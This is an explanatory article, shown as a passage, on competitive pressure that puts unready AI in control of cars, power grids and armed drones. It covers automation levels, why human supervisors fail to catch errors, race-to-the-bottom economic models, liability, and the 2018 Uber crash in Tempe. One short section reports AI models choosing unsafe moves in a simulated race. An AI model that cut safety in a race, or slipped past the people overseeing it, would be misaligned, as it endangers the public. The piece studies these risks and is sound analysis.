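# Premature deployment of AI in safety-critical control: how competition puts unready systems in charge of cars, power grids and drones

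## What does it mean to put an AI system in control too early?

Safety-critical control is the control of a physical process in which a wrong action, or no action, can kill people or cut off an essential service. Examples include driving a car through traffic, matching electricity supply to demand on a power grid, and steering an armed drone. People long did this work with the help of fairly simple automatic devices. Over roughly the last decade, companies and armed forces have handed parts of it to AI, which here mostly means software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

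Premature deployment means putting a system in control before there is adequate evidence that its risk is acceptable in the conditions where it will work. According to much of the writing on AI risk, competition causes this. A carmaker that waits for the evidence may lose the market to one that doesn't, and an army that waits may lose a war. Testing that claim against real crashes, blackouts and battles first requires distinguishing premature systems from merely flawed ones, and people can easily disagree about what counts as "adequate" evidence or "acceptable" risk.

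### Advice, supervision and closed loops

The danger from a bad output depends on what role a person plays between the software and the machine. An advisory system produces a warning, forecast or suggestion, and a person decides what to do. Under supervised control, the system operates the equipment while a person watches and must step in when it makes a mistake. Under closed-loop control, the system's output acts on the equipment without a person approving each action.

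| | Advice | Supervised control | Closed-loop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | A collision warning sounds and the driver brakes | The car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road | A robotaxi drives with nobody at the wheel |
| Power grid | Software forecasts tomorrow's demand and operators schedule the plants | Software adjusts generators while an operator watches and can override it | Software starts and stops power plants by itself |
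| Drones | Software marks vehicles in aerial video and an analyst decides on a strike | A drone flies itself to a target while an operator watches and can call off the attack | A drone finds and attacks targets with no link to an operator |

Not all of these systems are in service. AI had begun to forecast the next day's demand on the grid when Whittlestone and Clarke published *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022). The power plant software comes from *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief built around fictional but plausible disasters. In the story, a utility lets a program start and stop plants according to expected profit. An engineer elsewhere puts simulated data into a public feed by mistake, and within seconds the program shuts down several major plants and blacks out a region. A 2021 UN report on the war in Libya described drones with no link to an operator,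 and Whittlestone and Clarke say this may have been their first use in combat.

The columns overlap. When a car steers itself while a driver watches, nobody approves each turn of the wheel, so an engineer would call that loop closed too. It counts as supervised only because the driver has a duty to watch. A system that only gives advice can also, in effect, control what people do. In another of Arnold and Toner's stories, a targeting program only marks vehicles, and human analysts approve every strike. Insurgents have painted school buses with patterns that the program classifies as hostile, and in the heat of the moment the analysts order strikes on several of them.

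The standard vocabulary for cars comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and the middle ones matter most here. Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation, is the driver assistance that many new cars offer. The car steers and brakes, but the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take over at any time, "with or without warning" in the words of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a human must respond when it signals for help. At Level 4, the system handles the driving even if nobody responds, according to an older wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. Robotaxis use Level 4 systems, which work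 without a supervising driver but only within set conditions.

The levels describe the role that designers expect each party to play, not how well each party performs it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A higher level therefore does not necessarily mean a safer car, and a poor Level 4 car may well be more dangerous than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

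### Three ways of being unready

A system may do its own job badly, someone may use it in a setting it isn't suited to, or the person responsible for catching its errors may be unable to do so. These problems are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies.

Whether a system is doing the job it was built for depends on its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, loads or other conditions it was designed to handle. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, adopts a definition that also covers restrictions by place and time of day. If a robotaxi built for dry city streets hits a pedestrian on one, it has failed inside its domain. Arnold and Toner imagine a firm that teaches its driverless taxis to brake for human faces near the windshield. Engineers demonstrate the feature by stepping in front of speeding cars on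 a test range. The firm then sends it to every taxi, and the fleet starts braking hard beside city buses that carry advertisements showing a singer's face. Buses with advertisements are an ordinary part of city traffic, but the engineers' test covered almost none of the conditions the taxis would meet.

Machine-learning systems are particularly weak outside their domain. They tend to malfunction when conditions differ, even subtly, from those in their training data, a problem researchers call distributional shift. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point to power cuts that disable traffic signals and to overloaded mobile networks. Either could cause problems for hundreds of cars at once, because every car in a fleet has the same computer driver. The UK Department for Transport's consultation on safety principles, *Automated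 vehicles* (2026), includes a draft rule that a self-driving vehicle should drive itself only within its design limits and should have a strategy for when it may exceed them. Under such a rule, some failures outside the domain would count as failures inside it. A car built for clear weather would not have to drive in fog, but it would have to detect the fog and stop safely.

The remaining safeguard is the human fallback, the person expected to notice the system's errors and take over in time. Arnold and Toner write that researchers have repeatedly documented people coming to trust a system that seems reliable, even in situations its makers never considered, and no longer checking it. Even someone who is paying attention may fail to step in, because the display is confusing or because software can act in microseconds. Whittlestone and Clarke doubt that human approval can prevent accidents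 in critical infrastructure, because it is unclear how people could oversee decisions that are made too fast or that they can't understand. A maker who relies on a human fallback therefore needs evidence about how the person and the machine perform together, not just about the machine.

### Imperfect is not the same as premature

Every controller fails sometimes. Human drivers in the United States kill someone about once every 74 million miles, by the figures in Koopman and Widen, and those in the United Kingdom about once every 192 million. The Department for Transport writes in *Automated vehicles* that it is unrealistic to expect zero collisions from self-driving cars. A fatal crash therefore does not by itself show that a company launched too early. A company whose fleet has driven one million miles without a death may also have launched too early, because that distance shows very little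 about how often the fleet will kill.

Whether a deployment is premature depends on the evidence available when the decision is made. Suppose two firms put identical cars on the road, one after years of testing that supports its estimate of the risk and the other on a hunch. The cars will crash equally often, but only the second firm deployed prematurely, even if its cars turn out to be safe.

Koopman and Widen describe a utilitarian argument for accepting more deaths in the short term if that speeds up a technology that will later save many more lives. On this view, deploying a system that is worse than a human is not necessarily too early. They object that this exposes today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones, in the hope that the technology matures as promised. The utilitarian position is coherent, but it is hard to defend to the people who bear that risk.

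Most of the debate is about what a new system must outperform, and the obvious candidate is the average human. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that authorities should license such systems only if they promise less harm than human driving, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. If a system meets this condition, automated driving becomes an ethical imperative, according to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre. How much safer than humans a system should be is unsettled. Koopman and Widen cite a report that popularized a threshold of 10% better than humans, and a study that found people would merely tolerate systems four to five times safer, with a hundredfold improvement as the broadly acceptable goal.

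It is hard to measure how much safer a robotaxi is than human drivers. A new robotaxi on empty streets in fair weather is compared with an average that includes twelve-year-old cars, snow and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, a difference as large as the safety margin some people would require.

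A careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted the public on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about which standard to use. In *Automated vehicles*, the government proposes the careful and competent driver standard. It would judge cars mainly by their behaviour, such as whether they anticipate hazards and obey traffic rules. It rejects a numerical target for now because British trials are too small to show whether a car has met one.

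In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a similar standard in the first global regulation for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The British government expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027. It will apply only in countries that have neither objected nor opted out, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). The standard may be applied less strictly than its wording suggests, because proposed guidance treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

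An AI system that seems safer than human control can look more dangerous once it is compared with existing automation. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than human-driven ones. All of the gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and switching on the computer driver makes the same car more dangerous than driving it by hand. They call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of one safety device offsets the harm done by another feature. Some data support their concern. Early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated crash rate 11% higher with it on than with it off, after adjustment, though they still did much better than the national fleet. Existing automation is the natural comparison for AI in power grids, since protective relays and other conventional devices already act faster than any operator could.

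The last yardstick is who gets hurt. The European expert group's first recommendation, as Koopman and Widen report it, is that no category of road user should face more harm even when total harm falls. They quote a researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives on balance. The British draft is softer. Its aim is to avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which leaves room for a proportionate increase.

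These standards come from road safety and don't work well for weapons. An army may want to know how often a drone hits the wrong people, but it will weigh that against the disadvantages of fighting without the drone.

### Where the idea comes from

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) lists the use of untested AI alongside much larger dangers. It sorts several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is at fault. It classes "accident in critical infrastructure" as a human error involving narrow AI, the kind that handles one sort of task. It puts "early adoption of untested AI solutions" in the next row, with the somewhat more capable "robotic brains" that Turchin and Denkenberger thought might appear as early as 2024. They class early adoption as a risk that people take "rationally" (their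 quotation marks), meaning that someone accepts a small chance of a great disaster for personal gain and ignores that many others are doing the same. They suggest that the owners of large AI companies are the most likely examples.

The paper defined catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, so it explicitly excluded accidents with self-driving cars. It did use one such accident, the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, to show how failures combine: the safety driver was not watching the road, and the software needed to get better at recognising pedestrians. It described drone swarms as more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe on their own. The paper therefore gives only weak support to the view that early deployment in cars or drones threatens humanity. It also treated early adoption separately from arms races, which it listed among harms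 that arise from the interaction of many agents.

Later writers linked competition to the risks of deploying AI too early. Arnold and Toner listed competitive pressure first among the factors that make AI accidents more likely. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that did not use machine learning. Whittlestone and Clarke expected commercial pressure to deploy systems too autonomous for people to oversee, and thought that talk of a race between nations could lead developers to spend too little on safety.

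Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, made the "AI race" one of four main sources of danger, and defined it as competition that drives people to deploy AI unsafely although this is in nobody's interest. In their corporate version, firms with rigorous safety procedures are slower and lose ground to firms without them, so even careful firms are drawn into the race. In the military version, AI speeds up combat until people can no longer keep pace, which pushes commanders to remove humans even as a fallback. They give the example of a sane leader who may choose to automate after estimating a 10% risk of catastrophe from automating and a 99% risk of losing the war from holding back.

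Those percentages are made up for the argument. As precedents, Hendrycks and colleagues cite industrial disasters that didn't involve AI: the 737 MAX, the gas leak at Bhopal and the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. The case that racing leads to unsafe deployment of AI in charge of cars, grids or weapons rested mostly on analogy at that point.

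## Why would a firm deploy a system it knows is not ready?

A serious crash can cost a company far more than a few months' delay, but economists point to several ordinary business pressures that can still lead it to deploy a system before it is ready. Competition is one of them, but some of the others would push even a firm with no rivals.

The most familiar pressure to deploy early is the advantage of being first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, describe what a leading firm can gain: patents, customers who would find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce data, hardware and researchers. Testing takes time, during which a rival could get these advantages first. But they concede that being first may not bring an advantage. A firm that arrives second can copy the leader's research and wait until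 regulators have settled the rules, and some business scholars argue that latecomers often do better. In such a market, firms have little reason to cut testing to release sooner.

Part of the damage from a bad launch also falls on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A customer can look for a car with better brakes, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars are on the street. A firm tends to spend too little on preventing harm it doesn't pay for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the incentive to prevent harm is weaker when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A car crash is none of these, so the problem is probably milder for robotaxis than for software that makes a power grid slightly more fragile.

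Investors' deadlines also push firms to deploy early. A start-up with one year's money left will fail if it waits two years for evidence, but it may survive if it launches now. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists financial distress and managers' interest in short-term profits among the factors that can distort how much care firms take. Uber and Cruise both ran driverless-car programmes under this kind of pressure.

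Developers also need data. Machine-learning systems improve with examples, and the rare events that matter most, such as a mattress falling off a truck, turn up mainly on real roads. A firm has to put cars on the road partly to find out what they can't yet handle. This is a good reason to drive a lot of miles, but a much weaker reason to remove the human supervisor, since a supervised car encounters most of the same events.

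Finally, a firm may believe that a rival will launch anyway, so that holding back would protect nobody and only give the rival the market. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, treat this belief as one of the obstacles to slowing AI development. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, gave the opinion that firms would release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable".

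### A launch game

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two firms have developed driverless cars for a market worth 200 million. If they launch at the same time, each gets 100 million. If one launches early and the other waits, the early firm gets 150 million and the other 50 million. An early launch has a 10% chance of causing 600 million in harm, or 60 million on average, while waiting removes the danger. The firm responsible pays for a third of any harm, so launching early costs it 20 million on average.

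One firm's expected profit, in millions, is as follows.

| | The rival waits | The rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| The firm waits | 100 | 50 |
| The firm launches early | 150 − 20 = 130 | 100 − 20 = 80 |

A firm earns more by launching early whatever its rival does. It makes 130 million instead of 100 million if the rival waits, and 80 million instead of 50 million if the rival also launches early. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch early and each makes 80 million, although each would have made 100 million if both had waited. Each early launch also causes outsiders an average of 40 million in uncompensated harm.

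An early launch brings a firm 50 million in extra sales and costs it 60*s* million, where *s* is the share of the harm the firm bears. The firm does better by waiting only if it bears more than five sixths of the harm, or about 83%.

In this example, both firms would gain from a pact to wait once they pay for some of the harm. If they paid for none of it, each would make 100 million whether both waited or both rushed, so neither would have a reason to want a pact. A modest amount of liability can therefore give firms a reason to want a pact without being enough to make them wait on their own.

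A firm may launch early even without a rival. If it would make 200 million by waiting and 180 million by launching early, it will wait unless the delay costs it more than 20 million in wages and interest. An early launch is therefore poor evidence of competition unless one also knows what waiting would have cost. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the pressure on AI laboratories to race into impatience for profits, the risk that each laboratory imposes on others, and the contest itself.

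### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the launch game, an early launch always carries the same danger, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each competitor choose how far to cut safety. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but wrote that the model also applies to other races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

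- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e*, which they call enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

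When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team can overtake its rivals by cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. Against this, the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. That costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

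*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, that probability is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers it to zero with two teams but only to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

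| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse here because a team can see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can compensate only by taking risks. When everything is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. A team ahead by 0.3 takes only 30% of full precautions when *e* is 1, because taking more would tempt the runner-up to overtake it.

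Adding rivals usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, if skill and enmity both matter little.

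Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, conclude that hiding progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a secret lead before its rival responds. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race if that chance is low, and the leader holds back until safety or its rival catches up if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond when a rival stops holding back. Carmakers and utilities make decisions repeatedly, so the newer model is probably the better guide for them on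 this point.

Neither model fits a robotaxi very well. In both, a disaster ruins every competitor, and that shared danger gives rivals a reason to hold back together. But when a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, the rival firm stays in business and may even gain customers. The shared danger is then small, which is when firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race. The loss a carmaker would suffer itself can still restrain it.

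### When competition makes products safer

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market quickly, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made the companies pay for much of the harm from their failures. In such an industry, firms can compete on safety.

Competition makes products safer only if several conditions hold. The firm must know how safe its product is. Customers must be able to find out too, either before they buy or from the product's record, and must be willing to pay more for a safer one. The firm must expect to stay in business long enough for its reputation to matter. Where the victims are not customers, courts or regulators must make the firm pay. If all these conditions hold, dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival, which gives the firm a reason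 to improve safety.

Askell and colleagues doubt that AI meets these conditions. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and even its makers may struggle to predict how it will fail. Robotaxis arguably come closer to meeting them than most AI, because their crashes make the news. But fatal crashes are so rare that passengers could ride for years without learning which company is safer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because others keep part of the benefit. A carmaker that buys its driving software from a supplier may have a similar problem. Even a firm that spends more on safety than would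 maximize its industry's profit can still spend too little to protect pedestrians.

Where the market doesn't reward safety, firms may still cooperate on it. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each condition changes one number in the launch game.

| Condition | What it means | Number in the launch game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm thinks its rival will probably wait | The probability *p* that the rival waits |
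| Shared upside | Both firms gain more by waiting | 100 |
| Low exposure | A firm that waits alone loses less | 50 |
| Low advantage | A firm that rushes alone gains less | 130 |
| Shared downside | Both firms do worse if both rush | 80 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival waits, waiting pays only when 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*) is greater than 130*p* + 80(1 − *p*). It never is, so trusting the rival to wait isn't enough to make waiting pay. Suppose, however, that courts make a firm pay for all the harm if it rushed while its rival waited, because the rival had shown that waiting was practical. Rushing alone then yields 150 − 60 = 90 million, less than the 100 million from waiting. If both rush, each still makes 80 million. Waiting now pays for a firm that is more than 75% sure its rival will wait too. Two firms with the same cars and the same laws could therefore both wait or both rush, depending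 on what each believes about the other, and talk of an unavoidable race could help to cause one.

### Who pays for the harm

In the launch game, a firm waits if it expects to pay more than 500 million of the 600 million in harm. A law that made the firm pay for all the harm would therefore be enough to make it wait, provided it had the money.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Shavell also gives the example of a utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

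Let *x* be a firm's spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *L* the loss it would cause. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so it spends too little. In the launch game, a start-up that can pay at most 300 million expects to lose 30 million by rushing and gain 50 million in sales, so it launches early even though it is legally liable for the whole loss. A large technology company could pay for a fatal crash many times over, so this problem mainly concerns start-ups and accidents on the scale of a regional blackout.

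The type of liability also affects whether a firm waits. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that the problem of firms too poor to pay in full is less severe under negligence, because adequate care frees a firm from liability. Suppose that waiting cuts the chance of the 600 million harm to 2% instead of zero. Under strict liability, even a firm that can pay in full saves only 48 million by waiting, so it rushes to gain 50 million. Under negligence, if waiting counts as adequate care, the firm saves the whole 60 million and waits. But a court must then decide how much testing is adequate for a new kind of machine, and engineers and regulators have not settled that question.

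Poor firms also have little reason to insure themselves. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considered having governments require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Either rule may shut out firms that are poor but careful. Compulsory insurance also tends to improve safety only if insurers can see how careful the firm is. In the launch game, a fair premium for an early launch is 60 million, which is enough to make the firm wait. An insurer that can't distinguish an unready car from a ready one would charge the same for both, so the firm would have no reason to wait.

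Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, is more hopeful about insurers. They have inspected firms, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. But they have also underpriced risks to win business, so competition among insurers can make them less able to restrain competition among their customers. For the largest AI risks, Trout favours a law that pushes the major developers toward one specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly.

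Concern for reputation is most effective at preventing ordinary product accidents, where the victims are customers who can leave. One firm's accident can also damage the reputation of its whole industry. Several experts, including Trout, raise the possibility of an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that turned many Americans against nuclear power. Fear of such an event gives all firms in an industry a reason to be careful. But the firm that causes the accident bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, so each firm has less incentive to be careful than the industry as a whole.

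### Racing in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Playing Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one. It also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a rival who played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who played Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose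 in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe significantly more often. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they would play.

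The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race, playing Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe wins the entire prize, at a risk of 10% in the 90% group and less than 7% in the 60% group. Playing Unsafe once was therefore a good bet in every group, whatever maximum risk the instructions stated.

The clearest pattern came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, although it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe play mainly after both players had chosen Safe. Even then, the result was statistically significant only if the analysis included each player's first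 move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates link being behind to less Unsafe play.

More importantly, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can show how people behave within a race but not that they would have been more careful without one. It also left out harm to outsiders, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

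Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the people in the original experiment had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, while the AI models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although a simple reading of the race models suggests it would. The AI models probably did not always understand the game. In a separate check, one small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are at best weak evidence about how companies behave.

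### What the models leave out

The launch game and the race models give each firm a very simple choice. Real companies can launch in one district, limit the cars' speed or keep supervisors on board, and each option keeps some of the advantage of being early at a lower risk. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their division of firms into those that cooperate and those that don't is too crude, and that in practice it may be unclear whether a firm is keeping an agreement. The games also leave out any lives that an earlier launch might save.

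A more serious omission is that firms may not know the risk. In the launch game, both firms know that an early launch carries a 10% risk, but a real firm may have no good estimate and still sincerely believe that its car is ready. Trout expects such overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of start-ups.

Competition can make honest mistakes about safety more dangerous, even if no firm would knowingly gamble. Suppose five firms each test an unready system honestly, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one launches is about 41%. The first firm to launch will often be the one that most underestimated the danger. Higher damages would do little to stop it, because it doesn't expect to pay them.

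## What happened when Uber and Cruise hurried driverless cars onto the road?

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Investigators obtained internal records from both companies, which help show whether the firms knowingly put unready cars on the road or misjudged how ready they were, and whether their hurry to grow influenced that decision.

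### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the Uber crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It looks for causes and does not assign legal blame.

Uber's own automated driving system was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, around an 11-mile test loop with a human operator at the wheel. It was ten at night, the road was dry and the street lights were on. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk as the car approached at about 44 mph.

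| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path into the car's lane |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between those two predictions |
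| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Registered an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

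The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and on its class, because a vehicle in a lane, for example, will probably follow the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. Herzberg's class changed so often as she walked steadily across the road that the software treated her as a series of new objects, most of them apparently stationary or heading up the next lane. Classifying her correctly would not have solved the problem at once, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking the same pedestrian for a while.

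The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, because false alarms could otherwise make it brake violently for no reason. The operator got no warning during that second. The car would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, even if braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

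Removing the pause might not have saved Herzberg. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. Braking for the full 1.2 seconds under that limit would have slowed the car by only ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph, so it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. The prediction errors of the previous four seconds mattered more than the pause.

An ordinary Volvo of the same model might well have done better. It came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched this off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect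 sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy and also found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed down a lot. The NTSB concluded that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced.

The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

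### A test that depended on one person

Uber was testing unfinished software and expected it to make mistakes. Its operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this. Uber therefore knew about the hazard and relied on the operators to deal with it when the software failed.

Uber's cars carried cameras that filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had driven the same loop 73 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the others. It had no effective way to stop its operators from becoming complacent.

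Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the note-taking easier and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. But the operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was beside her to notice if she was using a phone. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

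Nobody at Uber's self-driving unit had the sole job of checking whether such changes were safe. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a person in the car without applying or getting approval, and set no conditions beyond those for ordinary traffic. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but other companies could still test under the same rules when the NTSB finished its report 20 months later.

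The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed the contributing factors as Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, Arizona's lack of oversight, and Herzberg's crossing where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. This ranking can be misleading because Uber could be almost certain that some of its 254 operators in Tempe would pick up a phone, even though it could not control whether a particular operator did so on a given night.

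### Was Uber in a hurry?

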